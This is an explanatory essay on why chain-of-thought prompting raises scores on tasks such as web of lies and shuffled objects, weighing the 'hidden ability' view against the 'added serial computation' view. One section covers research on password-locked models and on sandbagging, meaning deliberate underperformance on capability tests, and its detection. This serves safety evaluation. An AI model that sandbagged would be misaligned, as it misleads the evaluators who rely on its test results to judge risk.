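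Step-by-step prompting may not help even on a task that looks mechanical. *PAL* (2022), which is mainly about having a model write a program for a computer to run, reports that step-by-step prompting scored 10.6 points higher than direct prompting on reasoning about colored objects. It scored 12.5 points lower on repeat copy, a BIG-bench task outside BBH that involves repeating words in a given pattern.

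Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the scores from the BBH study and noticed that Codex did better than both InstructGPT and PaLM, which Suzgun and colleagues had not pointed out. Schaeffer's group suggests that training on code is the reason, and cites the work on Codex and common-sense tasks described earlier. This is plausible because a program breaks a problem into explicit steps and uses values from earlier lines in later ones, as a written solution to a word problem does.

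But the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on code, because PaLM's training text also contained some code, and the two models differ in their other training data and very likely in size. Codex also didn't beat PaLM on every test. In the January tests with step-by-step prompting, Codex scored higher on GSM8K (63.1% against 56.9%) but lower on SVAMP, another collection of word problems (76.4% against 79.0%).

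Comparing Codex with OpenAI's other models is even less helpful. In the January tests, text-davinci-002 scored 46.9% on GSM8K with step-by-step prompting, 16 points below Codex. But OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from this same Codex model, so the gap must come from something other than code training, perhaps text-davinci-002's later instruction-following training. A fair test would compare two models that differ only in the amount of code in their training data, and neither of the 2022 studies includes such a pair.

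### The six flat tasks under both prompts

*BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model for finance, includes the largest PaLM's answer-only scores from the BBH study. PaLM got 51.2% on web of lies, 53.6% on formal fallacies and 1.6% on multistep arithmetic, all close to chance. It got 62.4% on navigate, higher than guessing on 250 questions would normally produce. Tay and colleagues report only 55.3% for the same model on navigate with BIG-bench's default five-example prompt. So navigate was at best roughly flat, and whether it counts as flat depends on the prompt even when the model writes no steps.

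Step-by-step prompting clearly affected PaLM's performance on web of lies. For three of the other tasks, the newer models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested provide good evidence. The models' scores are below, first for an immediate answer and then with steps.

| Task | Chance | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | 50 | 51 → 92 | 58 → 95 |
| Multistep arithmetic | about 0 | 0 → 66 | 2 → 89 |
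| Shuffled objects, 3 | 33 | 33 → 63 | 27 → 82 |
| Shuffled objects, 5 | 20 | 16 → 58 | 19 → 84 |
| Shuffled objects, 7 | 14 | 16 → 45 | 13 → 74 |
| Navigate | 50 | 60 → 79 | 68 → 87 |

When these models answer without steps, they are still near chance on every task except navigate, much as the models of 2022 were. With steps, they improve on all four tasks by at least 19 points. Because the two models are almost the same size, these results can't show whether scores rise with size, or how much PaLM would have gained. On some of the language tasks in BBH, steps made both models worse. Llama's score fell from 63% to 53% on movie recommendation and from 71% to 62% on ruin names.

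Formal fallacies was not among the tasks in that study, and the evidence that step-by-step prompting helps on it is weak. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) gives scores for a version of PaLM 2, PaLM's successor. The model scored 63.2% on formal fallacies with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and 60.4% with no instruction. The BBH task has 250 questions, so the difference is seven answers, which could easily be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because a model may write out steps without being instructed to.

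Mehrafarin and Konstas did not test salient translation error detection either. It is a language task, and Codex's gains and losses on the language half of BBH were small, so there is little reason to expect accuracy on it to rise steeply with model size.

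## The view that the ability was present and the test missed it

With the same parameters, PaLM guessed on web of lies when given one prompt and answered nearly every question correctly when given another. On one reading, this shows that training had already given PaLM the ability, and that the curve was flat because the first prompt failed to draw it out. Wei and colleagues lean toward this view. Their title uses the word "elicits", and they stress that they did not fine-tune any model (train it further on examples of the task). If answer-only scores are a lower bound, as they put it, other prompts may raise the scores further.

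The writer Gwern Branwen argues more generally in *GPT 3*, a web page of experiments begun in 2020, that one good performance is enough to show that a model has some knowledge. Good answers to hard questions rarely come about by luck. A bad performance shows much less, because the cause may be a clumsy prompt, too few examples or poor settings for picking the next token. Branwen therefore thinks the important question is "whether any prompt works", and compares the problem to giving an IQ test to a child who dislikes the psychologist and can easily fail on purpose, though nobody aces such a test by accident.

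One of Branwen's cases is Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which GPT-3 had stayed at chance (50%) as model size increased. Branwen reports that better prompts raise the same model's accuracy above 70%. If that is right, GPT-3 needed neither a new architecture nor more parameters to do better than chance.

Although a single success can prove that some prompt works, repeated failures are still evidence that none does, even if they can't prove it. After fifty sensible prompts have failed, the next is less likely to work than the first was. Taken literally, the argument could also be used to dismiss every failure by any model, even a tiny network that has never scored above chance on any task.

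"Any prompt" needs a limit too, because a prompt can contain the answer. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say a model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not supply the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to translate like a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

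Worked examples fall somewhere in between, since they show the procedure without giving the answer to the new question. Wei and colleagues concede that in the coin and last-letter problems, the examples show the whole solution and the model only has to repeat the steps with new names. Evidence that the ability was already present therefore has to come from cases where the prompt supplies less of the solution.

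### How little the prompt has to supply

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question and let the model continue. They then gave the model its own text back with an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so that a program could find the answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for text-davinci-002.

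| Task | Question alone | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Date understanding | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Shuffled objects, 3 | 31.3 | 52.4 |

Shuffled objects is the most important row because it is one of the six flat tasks in BBH. Guessing gives 33%, so the model went from chance to well above it without an example of a swap in the prompt. On MultiArith, the full chain-of-thought prompt, with eight worked examples, scored 93.0%, which is 75 points above the bare question. The single sentence provided 61 of those points. The largest PaLM also improved on MultiArith with the sentence alone, from 25.5% to 66.1%.

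Kojima and colleagues tried 16 wordings on MultiArith. The nine that encouraged reasoning scored between 45.7% and 78.7%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing, so adding arbitrary text does not produce the gain. One of the better wordings, which proposed splitting the problem into steps, scored 72.2%. It came from *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), published a year before BIG-bench. That paper recommended making a model break a problem into parts before answering, partly as a better way to probe what models can do.

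Part of a gain can come from how the tester asks for the answer. On the coin problem with four people, text-davinci-002 scored 12.8% without steps under one answer prompt and 53.8% when the prompt was "The answer is". With the step-by-step sentence, the scores were 91.4% and 87.8%. The improvement was therefore 79 points with the first answer prompt and 34 with the second, mostly because the wording changed the score without steps.

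The sentence did not help small models, and it lowered text-davinci-002's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, from 68.8% to 64.6%. OpenAI had trained that model further to follow instructions and did not publish the data, which may have included worked solutions. But the sentence also improved the original GPT-3 models' scores, so instruction training cannot fully explain the gains.

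He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, went further and left the prompt alone. They changed the activity inside the network. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity in one layer as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The procedure had four steps:

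1. They ran each model on 1,000 GSM8K training questions, once with a request for the answer alone and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning.
2. They compared the features at the first token of the response and picked those that differed most between the two prompts.
3. They boosted these features one at a time and kept those that raised accuracy.
4. On new questions, they gave the answer-only prompt and boosted the chosen feature at the first token only. The model wrote the rest without interference.

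They did this with six models, without changing the models' parameters, and tested them on GSM8K and one BBH task, logical deduction with three objects. Each cell below gives accuracy with an answer-only prompt, then with the same prompt and the boosted feature, then with a step-by-step prompt.

| Model | GSM8K | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9 → 60.6 → 59.7 | 39.6 → 66.4 → 82.8 |
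| Qwen3 4B | 34.5 → 60.0 → 61.1 | 83.2 → 88.4 → 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4 → 74.0 → 78.1 | 59.6 → 65.6 → 50.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2 → 70.9 → 92.7 | 86.4 → 95.6 → 95.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 73.3 → 79.3 | 50.8 → 61.6 → 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7 → 88.8 → 96.1 | 94.0 → 93.6 → 100.0 |

On GSM8K, the boost recovers most of what a step-by-step prompt adds. This is good evidence for the view, because a boost to a single token can hardly contain a method for solving word problems. The BBH results are more mixed. Llama 3.1 gains 11 points from the boost and 26 from the prompt, and the largest model gains nothing. Logical deduction was also not a flat task in 2022, and all six models are much newer than PaLM. The experiment shows that a network can already be capable of step-by-step reasoning and need only a small trigger, but it cannot show that this was true of PaLM.

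He and colleagues also checked whether the feature just tracks wordy text. They asked Llama 3.1 to restate each problem using words like "First" and "Next" without doing any calculation, and the feature was less active than under the answer-only prompt. In the reverse experiment, they suppressed 25 such features in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 while it worked under a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8% on logical deduction and from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K, though the responses stayed about the same length. Boosting the feature is a cleaner test, because suppressing 25 features for the whole response may damage more than reasoning.

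Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, want this kind of evidence for claims about what a model can do. They think benchmark curves are not enough, and that a convincing case should identify a mechanism inside the network and show that interfering with it changes the behaviour. He et al. do this for the switch into step-by-step reasoning, but not for the procedure that then solves the logic problem.

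Their third test was GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each. The step-by-step prompt lowered the largest model's score from 41.9% to 19.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. He and colleagues conclude that GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning, but a length limit seems a more likely reason for the drop. Step-by-step responses averaged 495 tokens for this model and 510 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, with very little variation, as if the test had cut most of them off at around 512 tokens. If so, the models may do much better on GPQA with enough tokens to finish their answers.

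### How much training the prompt is worth

A prompt's benefit can also be measured by the extra training needed to raise the score as much. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with *C* operations reaches a certain score with chain-of-thought prompting, and a model of the same family would need *C′* training operations to reach that score without it, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

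They used published scores and ran no new experiments. For chain-of-thought prompting, they looked for cases where a smaller PaLM model using it beat a larger one without it. The ratio of computation between two PaLM models is roughly the ratio of their parameter counts.

| Task | Smaller PaLM, with steps | Largest PaLM, answer-only | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62 billion: 29.9% | 17.9% | about 9 |
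| Sports understanding | 62 billion: 93.6% | 80.5% | about 9 |
| Last letters | 8 billion: 18% | 7.6% | over 67 |

All three figures are minimums, because the smaller model did better each time. Writing out reasoning steps makes the output longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this makes a response up to ten times more expensive to produce but doesn't change the cost of training.

These figures are probably too high as a general guide. The largest PaLM had too little training for its size, so a better-trained one would have scored higher without steps, and the prompt would have looked less valuable. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeat the estimate for newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight datasets the gain is only between 1.2 and 2, although most of these tasks involve less mathematics. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, steps raised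 the larger model's score by more than ten points, but the estimated gain is 0.05, which would mean that steps are harmful. The calculation failed because the larger model did worse than the smaller one when both answered without steps.

The method breaks down in a similar way on a flat task. Suppose the answer-only score rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in training computation, and steps add *g* points. The compute-equivalent gain is then 10 to the power *g*/*b*. If steps add 20 points, the gain is 100 when *b* is 10, but the same 20 points give a gain of 10²⁰ when *b* is 1. On the last-letter problem, PaLM's answer-only score rose by 0.8 points between the two larger models, and steps added about 91 points to the largest model's score. The formula gives a gain of more than 10¹⁰⁰, far beyond any feasible training run.

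On web of lies, *b* is zero and the formula gives no number. Comparing pairs of models doesn't help much either. The smallest PaLM with steps scored about 45%, no better than the largest without them. If the middle model beat chance with steps, the pair would give "at least 9", but only because Google happened to train a model about nine times larger. Davidson and colleagues say that the measure stops being meaningful when more training doesn't improve the baseline, and that a high value may reflect weak scaling rather than a strong technique.

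So compute-equivalent gain is useful for GSM8K, where PaLM was already improving slowly with size, but not for the tasks that started the argument, where scores stayed flat. Even an infinite gain wouldn't favour the hidden-ability view, because we would also expect one if written steps provide something that more training cannot. Flat scores may rise in larger models, as happened when the largest PaLM solved the coin problem without written steps and smaller models could not.

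### Testing for abilities that are known to be there

Nobody knows independently what PaLM could do, so nobody can check whether a given test missed an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities, training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. In programming, for example, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion.

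A little fine-tuning was usually enough to recover the hidden performance. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming and mathematics problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the models answered without writing out steps, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter. Demonstrations on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on other kinds, and even abilities hidden behind a different password.

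Recovery was less complete when the demonstrations were often wrong or the model could not imitate them well. The team also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. This recovered most of the performance if the model already had a decent starting point, because when good answers almost never come up, training has few to strengthen.

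These experiments suggest a rough test for hidden ability, which is that very little help should produce a very large improvement. The step-by-step sentence fits that pattern on shuffled objects. The pattern isn't proof, because a few examples may also teach a simple new skill. Locked models are also an artificial case. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a team's attempt to detect and undo sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Training-based recovery had positive results, but the paper warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. The exercise had only ten test models and one team, too few to estimate how often such methods would work.

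A failed capability test reflects the limits of the prompt as well as those of the model. The difference between what a test draws out and what the same model can do with better prompts or tools is called the elicitation gap, and it matters most when the ability is dangerous. A developer who takes a low score at face value may release a model that others can improve cheaply. Davidson and colleagues find that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and a new prompt requires no training. They recommend testing with the best techniques available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a concerning level. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

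Greenblatt and colleagues add that testers should fine-tune the model and not rely on prompts alone. Failure after fine-tuning is much stronger evidence that the model lacks an ability, though still not conclusive. By that standard, the answer-only curves for BIG-bench are weak evidence, because the tests used one style of prompt and no fine-tuning.

### The same dispute over reasoning models

Developers now train models to write long chains of reasoning, often with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities or draws out ones the model already had.

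*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second answer. It compares trained models with their base models by pass@*k*, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts is right. The trained models score higher with one attempt, but the base models overtake them with many. The base models were also already fairly likely to write the reasoning that the trained models produce.

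A made-up example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems, but each attempt at one of those succeeds only 5% of the time. It scores 4.5% with one attempt per problem and about 89% with a hundred. A trained model that always solves the same 60% and never solves the rest scores 60% in both cases. The trained model is far more reliable than the base model but can solve fewer of the problems.

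Pass@*k* with a large *k* is close to Branwen's standard, since one successful attempt is enough. It has the same weakness, because with enough attempts some will succeed by luck. On a yes-or-no task such as web of lies, ten random guesses include the right answer 99.9% of the time, so pass@10 could not measure PaLM's ability there. Pass@*k* works better on problems with many possible answers.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training that presents problems in a planned order. Both positions can be right if the result depends on the training method. Even *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* finds that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can add new reasoning patterns.

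Part of the disagreement is about how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability. By Branwen's standard, a base model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts has the ability. Greenblatt's standard also requires that some reasonable prompt make the model succeed regularly. PaLM meets Greenblatt's standard on web of lies, since it gets nearly every answer right on the first attempt when prompted with worked examples.

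### A network with a page to write on

The main objection to the hidden-ability view is that "can do" could mean either with written steps or without them. With a step-by-step prompt, the model runs the same parameters many more times before it answers, and each run can build on the text so far. Many people can multiply two four-digit numbers on paper but not in their heads. If they failed a test without paper, it would be odd to say that the test had missed their ability to do it in their heads.

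The fact that no weights changed therefore proves only that PaLM could solve the web of lies task when allowed to write out intermediate steps. It leaves open whether PaLM had the answer, or could have produced it, when it had to respond without them.

Wei and colleagues tested whether worked examples help mainly by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. They kept the worked steps in the example prompts but moved them after the answer. If reminding were the main benefit, the examples should still have helped. But on GSM8K, LaMDA and PaLM scored about the same as with answer-only prompts, and did better only when they wrote the steps before answering.

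The internal-feature experiment by He and colleagues fits this as well. Boosting the feature triggered reasoning without a prompt asking for it, but the models still wrote the reasoning out. On both GSM8K and logical deduction, every model with the boosted feature wrote at least four times as many tokens as before. Llama 3.1, for instance, went from 3 tokens to 53 on logical deduction. The researchers also mention earlier work that changed only how the program chooses the next token, and that method also produced written steps.

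A defender of the view can reply that what matters is how well the model does when it can write out its reasoning, because people let models do so in practice. A safety tester learns very little from finding that a model cannot plan an attack without writing out the steps. For assessing what a model can do in use, the reply is right, and an answer-only test underestimates the model.

The view is a less convincing explanation of the flat curves. On Word in Context, if Branwen's figure is right, better wording was enough, and the model had the ability in the ordinary sense. On web of lies and shuffled objects, performance improved only with written steps. That evidence supports only the narrower claim that PaLM and text-davinci-002 had learned the individual steps, and how to carry them out in order, before anyone prompted them to. Whether they could also have reached the answer without writing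 the steps depends on how much computation fits into one forward pass.

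## The view that written steps add computation the model otherwise lacks

A forward pass goes through the same number of layers whether the question is "What is 2 + 2?" or a puzzle with fifty swaps. In each layer, attention first brings information from earlier positions to each token's position, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A layer processes all positions at the same time, so a pass does an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel. But no layer can use a result that a later layer produces. If the network computes in layer 10 that Jerry is truthful, it can only use this to determine whether Vina is truthful from layer 11 onwards. A long enough chain of such steps needs more layers than the network has, unless the network has a shortcut that handles several steps at once.

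Writing out steps gets around this limit. Once the model has written "Jerry tells the truth", the next forward pass can use those words from layer 1. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers, so an answer that follows 50 written tokens can depend on up to 51 × 96 = 4,896 layers of computation in sequence.

On this view, the answer-only curves were flat because the tasks need more serial computation than one forward pass provides, and chain-of-thought prompting helped because it let the model do more of it. A large mathematical literature supports this view, but its theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, while BBH questions are short.

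### What one pass can compute

Theorists describe the limit with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.

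A problem in this theory covers inputs of every length *n*, and the theory is about how the circuits that solve it must grow with *n*. In the three classes below, circuit size may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which is called polynomial growth.

| Class | Gates | Depth as *n* grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | fixed | Does the input contain a 1? |
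| TC⁰ | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | fixed | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | proportional to log *n* | Is a nested expression of true and false true? |

Each class includes the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but not that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, August 2026) lists as open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, though theorists generally believe it doesn't.

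All the models in these tests are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and so resemble circuits of fixed depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves two limits on transformers that answer without writing steps first. If the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, it can solve only problems in AC⁰. If the number of bits can grow in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the input length, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof of the second limit assumes numbers without an exponent part, but the survey lists the same limit from other papers that make different assumptions about rounding. Both limits hold even if the network's width grows polynomially with *n*. With that much width the limits are also exact, meaning that for each problem in the class, some transformer can solve it.

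### What written steps add

Li and colleagues also prove that a transformer with *T* written steps can solve any problem that has circuits with *T* gates, however deep those circuits are. In their construction, the network writes the value of one gate at each step. Later passes read that value as input, so a deeper circuit doesn't require more layers. To evaluate "*x* and not *y*", the network first writes the value of "not *y*". On the next pass, attention fetches that value along with *x*, and the feed-forward part computes the AND.

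The number of steps matters. The survey gives the following picture for networks whose precision grows with log *n*.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none, or about log *n* | only problems in TC⁰ |
| proportional to *n* | every problem that takes linear time, and none that takes more than quadratic time |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the problems that take polynomial time |
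| unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

The two middle rows assume an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions.

A handful of steps adds no computational power in theory because so few steps can produce only a small number of different texts. For an input of 1,000 bits, log₂ *n* is about 10, and ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 texts. A fixed-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one the transformer would have written.

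These theorems describe what a model could do with suitable weights. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length and store the circuit's wiring in the codes that mark each token's position. Their result doesn't show that training would produce such weights, or that PaLM had similar ones.

The claim that written steps solve problems outside TC⁰ also depends on the unproved belief that some problems with small circuits lie outside TC⁰. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) avoid this assumption in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* by using a specially designed task. The prompt contains *L* lookup tables followed by a query. The entry found in the first table, together with part of the query, determines where to look in the second table, and so on. The tables appear in the reverse of the order in which they are used. In GPT-style transformers, each position can use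 only earlier positions, so the network processes the last table to be used without access to the query or the other tables, which determine the entry it needs.

Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers cannot solve this task if

*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) in a layer, *d* is the size of each head and *p* is the number of bits per number. A much smaller transformer can solve it with just one extra layer, and so can a one-layer transformer that writes out the steps. The proof uses no unproved assumption, and it was the first of its kind for transformers with several layers. It doesn't transfer directly to shuffled objects, where the swaps come in the order in which they happen.

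A network can also gain depth by looping, which means feeding its internal activity back into itself without choosing any words. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026), the number of rounds grows with the total number of operations when a model writes out steps, but only with the length of the longest chain of dependent operations when it loops, provided the network is wide enough. For example, combining seven swaps into one rearrangement takes six combinations, but a solver can do them in three rounds by working on pairs. One pass therefore lacks further rounds of computation, which either written steps or looping can supply. The models of 2022 had no such loop, so they could get those rounds only by writing.

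### The flat tasks as growing problems

To apply the theorems to BBH, we have to imagine each task with ever longer questions.

| Task | What it becomes with long questions | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Web of lies | is the number of lies odd or even? | TC⁰, not AC⁰ |
| Navigate | counting turns and adding up moves | TC⁰, not AC⁰ |
| Shuffled objects, 3 | adding and subtracting remainders | TC⁰, not AC⁰ |
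| Shuffled objects, 5 or 7 | combining permutations | among the hardest problems in NC¹ |
| Multistep arithmetic, with nesting of any depth | evaluating a formula | at least as hard as any problem in NC¹ |

Web of lies requires computing parity, that is, whether a count is odd or even. No AC⁰ circuit can compute parity for every input length, but TC⁰ circuits can, because their majority gates can count. An answer-only transformer must therefore fail on long enough chains if its precision is fixed, but not necessarily if its precision grows with log *n*. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number however long the prompt is, so strictly speaking the fixed-precision limit applies to them. But it only matters for very long chains, and 16 bits are plenty for counting the lies in a chain of five people.

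Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, goes further and states that transformers provably cannot compute parity at any scale. The claim rests on a 2020 proof by Hahn. By Kurtulush's own account, that proof is about hard attention, where a position attends only to the earlier position with the highest score. Hahn extends the result to ordinary attention only under extra assumptions about smoothness. Without those assumptions the claim is wrong, because a transformer with growing precision and enough width can solve every problem in TC⁰, including parity. In practice, Li and colleagues found that a single layer was enough. Kurtulush also uses the claim to explain why models do well without steps on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that he labels parity-like. If the label were right and transformers could not compute parity, we would expect models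 to do badly on these questions without steps.

Tracking three objects looks as if it has to go swap by swap, but there is a formula that takes in all the swaps at once. Number the places 0 for Alice, 1 for Bob and 2 for Claire, and keep only remainders after division by 3. When two people swap, a ball at place *x* moves to place *s* − *x*, where *s* is the sum of the two people's numbers. If Alice and Bob swap, *s* is 1, so the ball at 0 goes to 1, the ball at 1 goes to 0, and the ball at 2 goes to −1, which has the same remainder as 2 and so stays where it is. After three swaps, a ball that started at *x* is at

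*s*₃ − *s*₂ + *s*₁ − *x*.

In the item worked through earlier, Claire and Alice swap (*s*₁ = 2), then Alice and Bob (*s*₂ = 1), then Claire and Bob (*s*₃ = 3). The ball ends up at 3 − 1 + 2 − *x* = 4 − *x*. Bob has it if this leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so *x* is 0, and Bob has Alice's yellow ball. The sum can be computed without first working out the result of each swap, so a circuit of fixed depth can do it for any number of swaps. Similarly, in Navigate, one round of counting the turns gives the direction of every move, and a second round adds up the moves.

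No such formula is known for five objects. Li and colleagues use a 1986 theorem by Barrington, which shows that combining permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, so a simple translation can turn every problem in NC¹ into a sequence of rearrangements. The problem is no easier when only swaps are allowed, because at most four swaps can produce any arrangement of five objects. Asking about only one object, as BBH does, doesn't make it easier either, because in Barrington's construction either every object ends up where it started or none does. So unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same, no answer-only transformer of fixed depth can follow arbitrarily long sequences, even with growing precision. A fixed-depth transformer can follow them if it writes a number of steps proportional to the number of swaps.

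Evaluating nested expressions of true and false is also NC¹-complete. Arithmetic is at least as hard, since "not *x*" can be written as 1 − *x* and "*x* and *y*" as *x* × *y*. These results apply only when there is no limit on nesting depth. At a fixed depth, the problem is in TC⁰, and the BBH example that comes to 123 only multiplies two bracketed expressions. Boolean expressions, the BBH task closest to this problem, did not have a flat scaling curve in 2022.

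The theorems are of little use for the other two flat tasks. Finding translation errors has no natural description as a circuit problem. In formal fallacies, checking whether long arguments are valid could in general take more than polynomial time, but the arguments in BBH are short.

### Replacing the steps with something else

If written steps help because they feed results back into the network, other text in the same place should help less. Wei and colleagues tested three replacements. In the first, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. In the second, it wrote one dot for each character in the equation. In the third, it wrote the steps after the answer. The scores below are for the largest LaMDA, in percent.

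| Task | Answer-only | Equation only | Dots | Steps after the answer | Steps before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 35.1 | 28.0 | 30.7 | 36.7 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 43.6 | 57.9 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 | – | 61.6 | 63.0 | 85.8 |
| Last letters | 5.8 | – | 7.2 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Coin problem | 49.0 | – | 50.7 | 50.2 | 99.6 |

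The dots rule out the simplest version of the view, in which any extra computation helps. A row of dots gives the model dozens of extra forward passes, yet its scores barely change. Li and colleagues explain this with their theorem. A dot carries no result to the next pass, so dots add parallel computation but no serial depth. This explanation fits the result well, but the test would probably have come out the same even if dots could help in principle, because LaMDA had very likely never learned to do anything useful while writing dots, and a few examples in a prompt don't teach it how.

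Moving the steps after the answer removed the whole gain on the coin and last-letter problems, as it had on GSM8K. On sports understanding, it left only 3.5 points of the 26-point gain.

The equation results fit this view less neatly. On SVAMP, whose problems are mostly short, an equation alone gave most of the benefit. On GSM8K it gave none, and Wei and colleagues think this is because the model could not turn such complicated wording directly into an equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 and answered 6. The equation takes 25% of the minutes instead of the points, and it equals 9, which is the right answer only by coincidence. With full steps, LaMDA got 5 points for the second period and 9 in total. So the steps also help a model understand a question piece by piece, which is a different kind of serial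 work from the kind the circuit theorems describe.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training small transformers from scratch on endless computer-generated problems. One group was trained to give the answer immediately, and another to write the intermediate results first. A third had to predict the same intermediate results during training but could not use them as input. Predicting intermediate results also makes learning easier, so the third group was needed to separate that benefit from the benefit of using them as input.

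Without written steps, accuracy at combining permutations of five objects was mostly about 20%, the level of guessing, but with them even networks with few layers did well. On all three problems that theorists believe to be serial, the third group usually did better than networks without written steps but much worse than those with them. On adding remainders, which a circuit can do in parallel, shallow networks in the third group managed moderately long inputs, though written steps still helped a great deal on longer ones.

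### Where steps help, and with which part of the work

If the view is right, written steps should help with calculation and formal logic, and do little for questions that depend on knowing or recognising something. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared prompts with and without written steps, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them.

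BBH showed the largest gain of any dataset outside those three categories, but it fell outside them only because Sprague and colleagues had classified it as a mixed dataset. They single out the navigate task, which looks like a spatial task but depends on counting steps.

They then ran 14 newer models on 20 datasets and saw the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and almost none on common-sense questions. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions that contained an equals sign or led the model to write one in its response. This split is a little circular, because a response is more likely to contain an equals sign when the model has found something to calculate, but the category averages do not depend on the split.

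Another experiment by Sprague and colleagues separates help with planning a solution from help with carrying it out. If a word problem asks how many people came when 48 is an overstatement by 20%, the plan is "people = 48 / 1.2", and carrying it out gives 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write such plans as short Python programs for mathematics and as formal statements for logic. The model then either gave the answer directly from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed the plan to a Python interpreter or an automatic theorem prover.

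On many datasets and models, having a plan did not account for most of the gain, and the models also needed to work through it. This is a stronger test than the dots because a plan is relevant text the model can write, and it still doesn't help much without intermediate results. The external program did better than the step-by-step model in most cases, even though a plan it could not read counted as wrong or as a guess. Sprague and colleagues therefore call chain of thought a "poor (but universal)" substitute for such a solver.

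These results show that models benefit from writing out calculations, but not that serial depth is the reason, because answer-only prompting also uses far less computation in total. Sprague and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would give it the same amount of computation, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

### Problems with more steps

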